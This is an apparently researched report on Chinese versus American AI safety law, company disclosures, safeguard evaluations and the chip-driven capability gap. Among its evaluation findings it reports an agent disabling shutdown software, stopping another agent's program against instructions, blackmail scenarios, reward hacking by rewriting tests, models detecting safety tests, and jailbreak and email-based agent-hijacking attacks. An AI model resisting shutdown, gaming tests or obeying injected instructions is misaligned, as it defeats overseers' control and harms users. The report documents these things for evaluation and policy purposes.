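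In February 2025 a group of Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, the country's counterpart to the AI safety institutes in Britain and the United States. It is linked to the state but cannot regulate companies. According to another Carnegie Endowment (2025) paper, the idea came from Chinese experts with international connections, who wanted a body that could discuss the most serious AI risks abroad and still fit into politics at home. The paper judged that some of them were sincerely worried about catastrophe, but that Chinese policy still put economic growth ahead of safety. That July the association held the first full session on AI safety at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. According to Concordia AI's *World AI Conference Recap*, the head of a major state-affiliated think tank warned there that AI could help people misuse chemical, biological,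 radiological or nuclear materials.

Officials have paid more attention to AI safety in 2026, partly because of OpenClaw, a popular AI agent that can operate a user's computer. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that several government agencies issued warnings about OpenClaw and that TC260 set up a working group on AI safety. TC260 later published a 90-page report on AI agents that identified 11 threats and proposed eight new standards. In September, *AI Safety in China* reported that the AI regulator had highlighted loss of control and the use of AI in biology, and that TC260 had released version 3.0 of its framework. In early November, an official at the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, said the country was speeding up new safety standards and ethical guidelines for AI developers.

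None of these controls requires developers to test a model for dangerous abilities before release. TC260's guidelines for responding to AI emergencies mention the risks of the most advanced models only briefly. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state think tank, runs safety assessments, but registration is voluntary (ChinAI, *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, 2026).

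Not everyone in the Chinese system seems to treat losing control of AI as an urgent risk. A major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the danger but gave it medium-to-low priority because it thought loss of control was unlikely in the near term, according to a report summarised in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. The think tank reached that judgement before the AI agent incidents of summer 2026, and officials may since have changed their minds.

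### Is Beijing closing its best models?

In the summer of 2026, several reports suggested that China was about to abandon its openness with AI. Reuters reported on July 8 that officials had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to China's top models, and that the officials were worried about American models such as Anthropic's Mythos (*Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models*, The Straits Times, 2026). A week later, MacCarthy wrote that China was moving toward requiring its most capable models to be closed and available only to approved users.

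There was no such rule at that point. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* (2026) found only reports of meetings and an unofficial proposal from a group of legal scholars. The options ranged from simple registration to keeping the best future models inside China.

Events that month suggested the opposite. On July 16 Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters and one of the best in the world at some coding tasks. The next day President Xi Jinping urged the World AI Conference to encourage open source, though he also warned about the speed of AI's progress, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026). Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* reasonably concluded that officials saw no unacceptable risk in the open release of Kimi K3 or of recent models from DeepSeek and Z.ai.

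A formal proposal followed on October 16. In Announcement 48, the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's list of restricted and prohibited exports. Companies would need a licence to export the weights, source code or design of a model that met any one of three conditions:

- its training took at least 10^26 operations;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
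- it ranks among the world's top ten on certain measures, which include performance, usage and safety.

The first condition alone would have covered no released Chinese model. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) cites estimates that the largest Chinese training runs used about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold. Four Chinese models met the second condition. Chinese developers, who are short of compute, often build models that use only a small part of their parameters for each word. A model that uses 50 billion of its 2 trillion parameters needs roughly as much computation per word as an ordinary model with 50 billion parameters. A rule based only on training compute would therefore underestimate such a model.

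The proposal would ban some exports, including AI tools that write malicious code capable of attacking critical infrastructure or military systems, and techniques for making dangerous microbes more harmful. These bans are the clearest examples of Beijing proposing binding law against misuse that worries people in AI safety. But an export ban wouldn't stop anyone from developing or using the same tools in China.

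The licensing plan for models is much looser than the summer's reports suggested. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), an analysis by an American law firm, explains that the rules would exempt technology already released as open source, and that new open-source releases might qualify for automatic approval. Foreigners could keep using a restricted model through an app or over the internet without Beijing's prior approval. A company would need a licence to install the model on servers abroad, though it might get one automatically if it owned the servers.

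If the exemption survives, the rules would do little to prevent misuse by criminals or terrorists. A company would need a licence to sell its weights to one foreign customer, but might get automatic approval to publish them worldwide. ChinaTalk also said companies had an incentive to publish large models quickly, before the final rules appear.

By late November, the only part of Announcement 48 in force was a requirement that companies register with the commerce ministry before exporting any of the listed technologies. The requirement covers sales of ownership, licences to foreign users and foreign takeovers, but Akin noted that its exact scope was still unsettled. The registration form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thought might refer to open-source releases. The public had until November 15 to comment on the rest of the announcement.

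Some companies have become more cautious in the meantime. Ding and Anderson, in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, reported in November that Alibaba had released its latest flagship model without the weights. The company may have been anticipating the new rules, but it also had commercial reasons. In The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all*, a visitor to Moonshot recalled its technicians saying that the research team preferred open models, while the marketing team wanted the higher revenue from closed ones. One company's decision to keep its weights private therefore isn't good evidence of a government order.

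Beijing may eventually regulate AI models according to their risk. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* describes a possible system in which the most dangerous models might face limits while weaker ones remained open. Such a system would be much closer to a safety control than the October proposal.

### Why the government might want controls, and why it might not

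The Chinese Communist Party has an obvious reason to control what AI tells people, because a chatbot that criticises the party could reach hundreds of millions of users. The same concern gives it a reason to fear losing control of AI altogether, even without persuasion from a foreign government. A government that worries about unapproved speech is unlikely to welcome an agent that ignores orders and spreads across the country's computers.

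The Chinese state also has reason to fear attacks. Chinese hospitals, banks and power stations run on software with the same kinds of flaws as American software, and a criminal can use an open-weight Chinese model against a Chinese target. A commerce ministry spokesperson justified the October proposal by citing the risk that non-state groups would attack critical infrastructure and the need to ensure that "AI remains under human control", according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

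The ministry had other motives too. ChinaTalk judged that the rules on advanced models were mainly meant to protect intellectual property. The proposal would also make it harder for foreign firms to buy Chinese start-ups, as Meta tried to do with the agent company Manus before officials reversed the deal. The exemption for open-source models suggests that preventing misuse was not the main concern, though it may still have been one of the ministry's aims.

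Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argued in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. If they are right, the Chinese government is under less pressure to sacrifice safety for speed. But outsiders can only guess at the leadership's intentions, which could change if Chinese companies came close to taking the lead.

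China's wish to catch up gives it a reason to loosen its AI rules, and has already led it to do so at least once. An early draft of the 2023 regulation would have required all training data to reflect "core socialist values". According to The New York Times' *Move Fast, but Obey the Rules*, this would have set Chinese companies back by months, because they could not have trained on much of the wider internet. The final version was less demanding.

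*China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes this as part of a cycle in which China's leaders relax the rules to promote growth when they think the country is behind in technology, then tighten control again when they feel strong. The October 2026 proposal fits the pattern, since it came after a summer in which Chinese models narrowed the gap with American ones. But it is only one more case, and the tightening that the paper describes was mostly ideological. A more confident Beijing might demand stricter censorship without requiring tests of whether a model can help make a weapon.

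Openness also brings China benefits that strict release rules would put at risk. Developers around the world build products on Chinese models because they can download them for free. The Jamestown Foundation says that open models also help create a market for Chinese AI chips and spread Chinese technical standards to developing countries.

A government that wants safe AI may still apply its rules badly. China's internet regulator publishes the names of the services it has cleared, but not their test results, and Chinese journalists have little freedom to investigate failures that would embarrass the state. If an official approved a dangerous model under pressure from a powerful company, outsiders might not find out until something went wrong. The government can also exempt its own army and intelligence services from any rule it makes.

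### What US law required at the same time

The claim that China takes "fewer precautions" implies a comparison with the United States, where the legal duties on AI developers have changed several times.

| Date | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Security assessment and registration for public AI services | No AI safety law, only promises that leading companies made to the White House |
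| Late 2024 | The same, with TC260's detailed test standard | An executive order from October 2023 telling developers of the largest models to report safety tests to the government |
| September 2025 | Labelling of AI-generated content added; Framework 2.0 issued as advice | No federal duty, since President Trump had revoked the order in January |
| January 2026 | Higher maximum fines under the Cybersecurity Law | California's SB 53 takes effect |
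| November 2026 | Registration of certain AI exports added; licences for top models proposed | SB 53, a voluntary federal framework, and export controls used to restrict individual models |

California's SB 53 applies to large companies that train models with more than 10^26 operations. Each must publish and follow a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. Companies must also report serious safety incidents to the state, and the law protects employees who report dangers. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which, like the Chinese maximum, is small for a large AI company. No binding Chinese rule requires a comparable plan. But SB 53 lets each company decide how much risk to accept, and it doesn't require official approval before a model is released.

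The US federal government has set fewer written requirements than California, but it has intervened more directly. ITWeb's *Rogue AI agents spark calls for jail time* reports that Trump rejected what he called "overly burdensome regulation" and introduced a voluntary framework for the most advanced models. More than 20 state attorneys general have urged Congress to pass binding rules. MacCarthy observed that officials have used export controls to decide which American models are available to the public and which are restricted to approved users. The United States therefore already had the kind of restriction he expected in China.

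Chinese law has consistently been stricter than American law on public chatbots. The United States has had the stronger written rules on catastrophic risks since January 2026, mostly because of one state. For nearly all of 2025, neither country legally required developers to test whether their models could help with weapons or showed signs that they might escape control.

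## How well do Chinese AI companies and models do on safety?

Chinese AI companies publish much less about safety than the leading American ones, and testers have often found their models easier to misuse. But the Chinese companies vary a lot, some American developers do no better, and there were signs of improvement during 2026. Many of the comparisons measure whether a chatbot refuses harmful requests, which is only part of what matters for misuse and is weak evidence about loss of control.

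### What developers publish about their tests

Anthropic reported in a May 2026 paper that only three of 13 top Chinese developers had published safety results as of 2025, but it didn't name who did the count. The research firm SemiAnalysis later looked at 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026, and found published safety results for 31 of them, or 3.6%, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. Only nine models had results available by the time of release.

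The counting rules were strict. According to Arab 48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026), a release counted only if the company gave a number or a substantive finding about that particular model, such as how often it produced harmful output. A general statement that the company had tested it wasn't enough, and a flagship's results didn't count for its smaller versions. A company that tested its flagship thoroughly and released it in eight sizes would have only one release out of eight counted. The count also starts in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. SemiAnalysis itself warned against using the figures to rank companies, and it gave no American percentage for comparison.

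It also found that no major Chinese developer had released a leading text model with public tests of dangerous abilities covering cyberattacks, biology and loss of control, a finding that doesn't depend on these rules. Anthropic similarly wrote that none of the 13 developers had disclosed tests for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published safety reports for some of their major models.

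A company may test a model without publishing the results. DeepSeek says in a public document that it evaluates its models' safety, attacks them to find weaknesses and runs internal systems for managing risk. But outsiders can't check how hard its testers tried or what they found.

Some testing by the Chinese state has the same problem. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, the state think tank that runs voluntary assessments, withholds models' names in most of its published results. It reported, for example, that one Chinese model's rate of harmful output rose by 200% under attack, without identifying the model. In July 2025 it released results for 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu. ChinAI reports that the academy rated two of them high risk, nine medium, three low and one "controllable". In February 2026 the academy expanded its tests to include the risks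 of the most advanced models, according to Concordia AI.

### Promises and frameworks

In December 2024, a group of Chinese companies signed AI safety commitments. According to the China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media, the signatories included DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Zhipu, and the pledge included a proposed system for testing models during development. China Daily reports that 17 companies signed and that the AI Industry Alliance of China coordinated them.

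Singer (2025), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, saw a surprising consensus between leading developers in the two countries and thought they might agree on joint safety measures. The China Media Project was more sceptical that Chinese and Western companies meant the same thing by "AI safety".

Nobody outside the companies can say with confidence whether they kept the pledge, since they may be testing in private. The commitments that companies from several countries made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 are easier to check. The signatories, including Zhipu, promised to publish a framework stating which risks they would consider intolerable and how they would avoid them. None of the Chinese signatories had done so by October 2025, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, though compliance was also uneven among signatories from other countries. DeepSeek did not join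 a second round of Chinese commitments. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* reported that Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had no published framework, and neither did DeepSeek or Alibaba.

In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a detailed framework for monitoring and managing the risks of advanced AI. The laboratory also tested about 20 Chinese and Western models. It found that AI had become good enough to pose some risk of helping with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and that models were showing early signs of deception and of being able to copy themselves. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark noted in his newsletter, Import AI, that Western laboratories had found much the same.

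Chinese researchers therefore know how to run these tests. But the framework doesn't bind DeepSeek or Alibaba, and a test by an outside laboratory is a weaker safeguard than one the developer must pass before release.

### Recent changes at the leading companies

The clearest case of a Chinese company weakening a model for safety is Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, introduced in October 2026. Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data and from the tasks the model practised on. On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model scored 81.0%, while a similar version without these measures scored 90.5%, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. Moonshot said it didn't want to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

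This kind of measure suits open-weight models because teaching a model knowledge it never acquired takes suitable data and computing power, and is harder than removing its refusals. But the reduction was modest, and K3.1 Pro was still better at hacking than its predecessor.

DeepSeek has worked on reward hacking, in which a model learns to get a high score in training without doing the task properly. For example, a coding agent might rewrite the test that checks its program instead of fixing the program. An agent that learns to cheat its supervisors in training may also cheat them afterwards, so the problem bears on loss of control. Concordia AI covered DeepSeek's methods in October, along with a new safety department at ByteDance. In September, Concordia AI reported that Z.ai had released its GLM-5.3 model in stages, which can give a company time to find problems before everyone has access.

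The Future of Life Institute also found some strengths at Z.ai and Alibaba. Z.ai had some protections against the dangers of using models inside the company, which China's chatbot rules don't cover. Alibaba disclosed more than its peers about its models' tendency to misbehave, and had safety staff in the team that builds its Qwen models and in the wider company.

### How the companies compare overall

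The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades companies twice a year. For the July 2026 edition, seven experts judged nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence available up to June 3. The experts included the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell and Yi Zeng, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing. The table shows the overall results and three of the six categories.

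| Company | Country | Overall grade | Score (A = 4.0) | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- |
| OpenAI | US | C | 2.28 | C+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | US | C | 2.01 | C+ | C | C |
| Meta | US | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | D- | C- |
| Z.ai | China | D- | 0.88 | F | C- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | D- | 0.87 | F | C- | D- |
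| xAI | US | F | 0.65 | D- | F | D |
| DeepSeek | China | F | 0.47 | F | D- | F |
| Mistral | France | F | 0.33 | F | F | F |

The five American companies have an average score of 1.78, compared with 0.74 for the three Chinese companies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind account for much of that gap, since xAI scored below both Z.ai and Alibaba. The Chinese companies did worst on risk assessment, which covers tests for dangerous abilities and access for outside testers. Z.ai and Alibaba did better than Meta on current harms, which includes standard tests of how models behave.

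The index rewards disclosure, so a company with good private tests would still get a poor grade. Z.ai and four of the American companies answered the institute's survey, but Alibaba and DeepSeek did not, so the panel had less evidence about those two. On the other hand, the institute thought that the Chinese companies' ratings largely reflected China's regulations rather than their own initiatives. Z.ai and DeepSeek received lower grades than in the previous edition, as did OpenAI and xAI.

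### Do the models refuse dangerous requests?

In his ChinaTalk interview in early 2025, Amodei said that Anthropic had tested whether models would produce information about bioweapons that was hard to find on Google or in textbooks. He said DeepSeek's model had done worse than basically any other the company had tested, with "absolutely no blocks whatsoever". He gave no figures, and he added that he didn't think the models of the time were dangerous in this way, though they might become so within a year or two.

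At about the same time, the American networking company Cisco tested several models with a standard set of harmful prompts. DeepSeek's R1 failed to block any of them. Meta's Llama 3.1, an American open-weight model, did only slightly better, failing to block 96%, and OpenAI's closed GPT-4o failed to block 86%.

The most widely cited comparison came in September 2025 from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department. CAISI evaluated three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) and four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). Part of the evaluation tested resistance to "jailbreaking", which means wording a request to get round a model's safeguards, for example by asking it to play a character who has no rules. With a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528, which CAISI considered DeepSeek's most secure model, complied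 with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

CAISI also tested how easily an attacker could hijack an AI agent, for example by hiding instructions in an email that the agent reads while working for its owner. Agents running on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow the malicious instructions as agents running on leading American models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole passwords.

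CAISI had reasons to want a result that favoured American companies. President Trump's AI Action Plan had directed it to evaluate Chinese models, and its job includes helping to secure American leadership in AI. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called relying on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted" when he announced the findings. These incentives could have affected which tests CAISI chose and which results it emphasised, but a gap between 94% and 8% is too large to attribute to presentation.

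Part of the gap may come from how CAISI ran the models. It tested DeepSeek's models from downloaded weights rather than through the company's own service, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. A company that offers a model online can add filters that block dangerous questions and answers, but those filters don't apply when someone runs the weights elsewhere. The results are therefore better evidence of what a criminal could do with a downloaded copy than of how safe DeepSeek's app is.

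Open weights probably don't explain the whole difference, though. The American models CAISI evaluated included gpt-oss, whose weights are also public, and TechRepublic reports that the American models complied in only 5 to 12% of cases. If gpt-oss was in that part of the evaluation, an open-weight model can resist a common jailbreak much better than DeepSeek's did.

A test by Holistic AI, which sells AI testing services, shows how much Chinese models differ from one another. TechRepublic's *The Chinese AI Surge* reported the scores, which the table converts into the share of attacks that succeeded and lists beside the earlier results.

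| Tester | Chinese models: harmful requests that got through | American models: harmful requests that got through |
|---|---|---|
| Cisco, early 2025 | DeepSeek R1 100% | Llama 3.1 96%, GPT-4o 86% |
| CAISI, September 2025 | DeepSeek R1-0528 94% | Reference models 8% |
| Holistic AI | MiniMax M2 0%, DeepSeek V3.2 13%, Qwen3 VL 16%, Kimi K2 58%, QwQ 68% | Claude 0%, GPT-4.5 3% |

The rows are not directly comparable because each tester used its own prompts and attacks, so DeepSeek's apparent improvement from 94% to 13% may partly reflect easier attacks. The models in Holistic AI's test can be compared because they all faced the same tester. The best Chinese model there matched Claude, while the worst failed on two thirds of the attacks. Results varied widely even within one company, with failure rates of 16% and 68% for two Alibaba models.

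Concordia AI, which is based in Beijing and has no obvious reason to favor American companies, also found the strongest safeguards in American models. Its monitoring report for the third quarter of 2025 covered models from 15 developers around the world. According to *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, only the Claude and GPT families consistently scored above 80 out of 100 for safeguards. Google's models were also in the study and did not consistently score that high, so the gap was not simply between the United States and China.

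Newer results are mixed. According to Anthropic's May 2026 paper, an independent assessment published in April found that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 failed to refuse requests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons far more often than leading American models. The paper's 94% and 8% figures came from CAISI's evaluation, which was eight months old by then. Concordia AI reported the same month that safeguards against misuse were improving across the models it tracks.

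CAISI's later work adds limited evidence on this question. Its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro (CAISI (2026)) compared capability and cost, not safeguards. In July, it examined Moonshot's Kimi K3 with Britain's AI Security Institute. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the model's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting to write software exploits or attack a simulated company network. The model completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts. The attack would take a human expert about 20 hours, though the network was weakly defended. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full abilities, so the results don't show which country's models are more likely to refuse such tasks.

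### Filters and language

The service used to access a model affects a test's result, because a company's filters can hide what the model itself would do. Anzen Research, which audited Kimi K3 after its release, warned that some of the audit's refusal figures measured the provider's behaviour as well as the model's.

A model's safety results may also depend on the language of the test. CAISI found that the answers of another Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, agreed with Chinese Communist Party talking points about 26% of the time when testers asked in Chinese and 7% in English. That was a test of censorship, but it shows that the same model can behave very differently in different languages. Chinese developers have to pass an official review for the domestic market, so they may train refusals more thoroughly in Chinese. If so, an English test would make their models look less safe than they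 are for Chinese users, though it would still fairly measure what an English-speaking criminal could do.

### Do the models stay under human control?

A model that refuses every request for help with weapons can still cause harm while carrying out a harmless task. Fangcun AI, a Beijing safety group whose core members come from Tsinghua University, tested DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, released in October 2026, for this kind of failure. It ran 34 evaluations of whether an agent built on the model would exceed its instructions, evade oversight or improperly influence people.

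In one scenario, the agent received a warning that software was about to shut it down. It disabled the software in 39% of tests, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*. When Fangcun explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, the figure fell to 2%. In a longer task, the agent stopped another agent's program to free up memory, even though it had been told not to interfere. Explicit instructions were therefore not reliable across these tests, which is worrying for anyone planning to leave agents unsupervised.

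Fangcun also found that the model was safer than earlier V4 versions in several tests, including one involving blackmail. Global Times' *Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety* adds that the model matched or nearly matched leading closed models in several areas. Global Times is a state newspaper and may have been glad to report this, but Fangcun took no money or special access from DeepSeek and also published the model's failures. Fangcun's chief executive, Li Xiaojian, said the problems were common to large AI models and not specific to DeepSeek.

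Models increasingly detect safety tests, which makes all safety test results harder to trust. Fangcun said that V4.1 often appeared to recognise a test. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported in June that Chinese models had gone from almost no test awareness to nearly the level of American models within a few months. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus had the highest score in that research, almost 80%, according to The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*.

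If models behave better when they detect that they are being tested, tests will overstate the safety of both countries' models, and may overstate it more for the American ones. Clement Neo, a co-founder of the laboratory that did the research, told the South China Morning Post that Western companies such as Anthropic had invested heavily in studying this risk, while Chinese companies had concentrated on capability. Concordia AI, which monitors models from both countries, reported in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control was stagnating.

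### Would today's practice continue with more dangerous models?

Chinese companies now take fewer visible precautions than Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The evidence is strongest for public testing of dangerous abilities and weakest for loss of control. It is less consistent for refusals, which vary widely within China.

A refusal score is also a poor guide to how much a company's safety controls reduce the hazard. Once the weights are public, a starting score of 6% or 92% makes little difference to a capable attacker, who cares more about what the model has learned. The developer of a closed model can also stop misuse in other ways, such as monitoring for suspicious requests and closing accounts.

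A company's safety practices may change as its models become more dangerous. Developers that trail the leaders by several months have less reason to pay for elaborate bioweapons tests, particularly if they believe their models can't yet help much with making such weapons. American companies have also tied precautions to capability. In the ChinaTalk interview, Amodei said Anthropic's policy was that it would strengthen its security against theft as its models reached specified capability levels. Moonshot's decision to filter K3.1 Pro's training data suggests that a Chinese company can also respond to growing danger.

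Companies can also become less careful. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached dangerous limits. It also found that some now made a pause depend on what competitors did. The current American advantage in safety practice might therefore shrink as models approach those limits.

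Moonshot changed its approach only after it had released K3. The British and American testers published their findings about K3's safeguards on July 23, and Moonshot published the weights four days later. K3 could attack only small, poorly defended networks, so the delay in adopting stronger precautions probably did limited damage. If a model could guide someone through making a biological weapon, adding precautions in the next version would be too late.

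## How much do the restrictions slow a rival, and for how long?

In late 2026 the best Chinese models were roughly six to nine months behind the best American ones. The chip restrictions explain only part of that gap, because American companies would probably have more chips than Chinese ones even without them. Chinese developers also narrow the gap by copying American models, smuggling in chips and renting others abroad.

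### How a shortage of chips becomes a delay

Building a model starts with pretraining, in which the model learns basic abilities from a huge amount of data. A large pretraining run can use tens of thousands of chips for weeks or months. A developer with fewer chips has to train a smaller model, wait longer for the run to finish, or train new models less often.

A laboratory with fewer chips also learns more slowly. Researchers test new ideas on small models before a large training run, and a laboratory that can run a hundred of these experiments a week will find the useful ideas sooner than one that can run ten. DeepSeek has found ways to get more out of each chip, and some people argue that scarcity makes Chinese engineers more inventive. But American companies can read about DeepSeek's methods and adopt them too.

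The shortage may be most visible after training, when a company needs chips to serve its users. In July 2025 Moonshot released Kimi K2 to great acclaim, then had to apologise for how slowly it ran. DeepSeek delayed a model to avoid the same problem, according to Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them*. A company with slow service loses customers and income. Publishing the weights partly gets around this, because foreign companies with plenty of Nvidia chips can then run the model for customers. It doesn't help a Chinese agency that wants to run the model in secret.

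### How far behind are Chinese models?

Most estimates of the gap are the number of months between the release of the best Chinese model and the earlier release of the American model it now equals. The research group Epoch AI, which combines many tests into one index, found an average gap of seven months since 2023. NDTV reported that Britain's AI Security Institute put leading Chinese open-weight models four to seven months behind. An interview published by the Council on Foreign Relations after the release of Kimi K3 gave six to eight months, and Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* gave three to six. In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* said the gap might grow to nine months.

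| Source | Chinese models' distance behind | Remarks |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 7 months | Average since 2023; between 4 and 14 at different times |
| AI Security Institute, in NDTV | 4 to 7 months | Open-weight models only; 6 to 10 months for most of 2025 |
| Council on Foreign Relations | 6 to 8 months | After Kimi K3 |
| Hindustan Times | 3 to 6 months | October 2026 |
| Tom's Hardware | Up to 9 months | A forecast, if the new obstacles last |

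For a few weeks in the summer, the American lead seemed to have disappeared. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) pointed out that Kimi K3 had beaten the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI at front-end coding, or building the parts of a website that users see. That was one skill, and the American companies soon moved ahead again. By late November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on an index of many tests run by the firm Artificial Analysis, while the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. The firm had recently changed its methods in a way that slightly hurt the Chinese models, but not by enough to explain the 18-point gap.

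All these comparisons use public release dates. A December 2026 analysis in ChinaTalk argued that they understate the American lead by about two months, because Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their strongest models in-house for months while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly.

### From 16 times the compute to seven months

The most detailed attempt to convert chips into months comes from the Institute for Progress, the think tank whose recommendations included extending the American lead. As ChinaTalk sets it out, the estimate has four steps:

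1. The top American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese rent abroad.
2. Judging by how capabilities have grown with compute in the past, this advantage alone should put the Americans about 13 months ahead.
3. Distillation gives Chinese developers back about 6.5 of those months.
4. That leaves a gap of about 6.5 months, close to the seven that Epoch observed.

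A factor of sixteen is four doublings, so in the second step each doubling of compute is worth a little over three months. If Chinese laboratories doubled their compute, the lead from compute alone would shrink from 13 months to about 10. If they lost half their current compute, it would grow to about 16. Very large changes in the supply of chips therefore produce fairly small changes in the lead.

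The 16-fold ratio compares leading laboratories, which is the right comparison for judging who can train the best model. The ratio between whole countries is smaller. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, customs records suggest that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips China makes itself. At the same rate, this sevenfold advantage would amount to a lead of about nine months. China could narrow the gap between laboratories by concentrating its chips in one company, but that would leave fewer for everyone else there who needs them.

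Converting compute to months also assumes a rate of progress. For a 16-fold advantage to equal 13 months, American developers' effective compute (the combined effect of more chips and better methods) must grow about thirteenfold a year. That is plausible. Amodei guessed in early 2025 that better methods alone contributed a factor of four, so extra chips would have to contribute a factor of about three. If effective compute grew only eightfold a year, the same advantage would equal 16 months. If it grew thirtyfold, because AI had begun to speed up AI research, the advantage would equal less than ten months, though much more would happen in each month.

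The third step has the weakest support. It rests mainly on a few experiments, including those in which DeepSeek trained small models on the output of its own R1. The close match with Epoch's seven months is also less impressive than it looks. If the true gap is nine months, as the ChinaTalk author thinks, and copying shortens it by at least 6.5, Chinese developers would be more than 15 months behind without copying, not 13. In that case, compute can't be the whole explanation. The Americans might also have better data, more money or slightly better talent.

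The estimate also doesn't isolate the effect of the restrictions. China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI, so they couldn't have bought as many chips as the Americans even without the restrictions. If they would have had a quarter of the Americans' compute instead of a sixteenth, the restrictions account for two of the four doublings, or about 6.5 months. If distillation recovers half of that, as it does of the whole lead in the Institute's estimate, the restrictions have set the best Chinese models back by a little over three months. A different guess about how many chips they would have bought might give one month or six, but it is hard to get from these figures to the two-year lead Amodei once hoped for.

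### What copying can and cannot do

Developers used to improve models mostly by training them on more text. American companies now spend over half of their compute on reinforcement learning and related techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, such as a hard maths problem, many times, and training strengthens whatever led to success. Most attempts fail, so the method uses a lot of compute. A developer who can get finished solutions from a stronger model skips much of that trial and error. DeepSeek raised a small model's score on a maths test from 14.6% to 45.8% by training it on 800,000 examples from its most powerful model.

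Distillation therefore saves computing power, which the restrictions make scarce. Anthropic said in September that it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models to suspected distillation by Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. Moonshot says that Kimi K3's gains came from changes to the model's architecture. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington estimated that without distillation the gap could almost double, which agrees with the Institute for Progress.

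Copied examples are less useful for long tasks. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) explains that the copying model, or "student", learns from situations its teacher got into, but in use it meets situations created by its own mistakes. An agent trained on a thousand successful software repairs may misread a file in the second step and reach a situation that no example covered. A model that practised the task itself has made such mistakes before and learned to recover. Chinese developers can add this practice to the copied examples, and for programming they can check the results automatically by running tests. But practice takes compute, so a shortage of chips still holds them back.

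Some people doubt that distillation matters so much. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* judged the impact of the campaigns Anthropic had disclosed to be very mixed, and said that much distillation is routine work, such as cleaning up existing data. Laboratories can also follow a leader in other ways. The ChinaTalk author prefers the word "drafting", from cycling, where a rider saves energy by staying close behind another. A laboratory that trails by a few months can reuse methods others have proven and buy training data after the price has fallen. Epoch AI noted an older example from biology, in which a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release.

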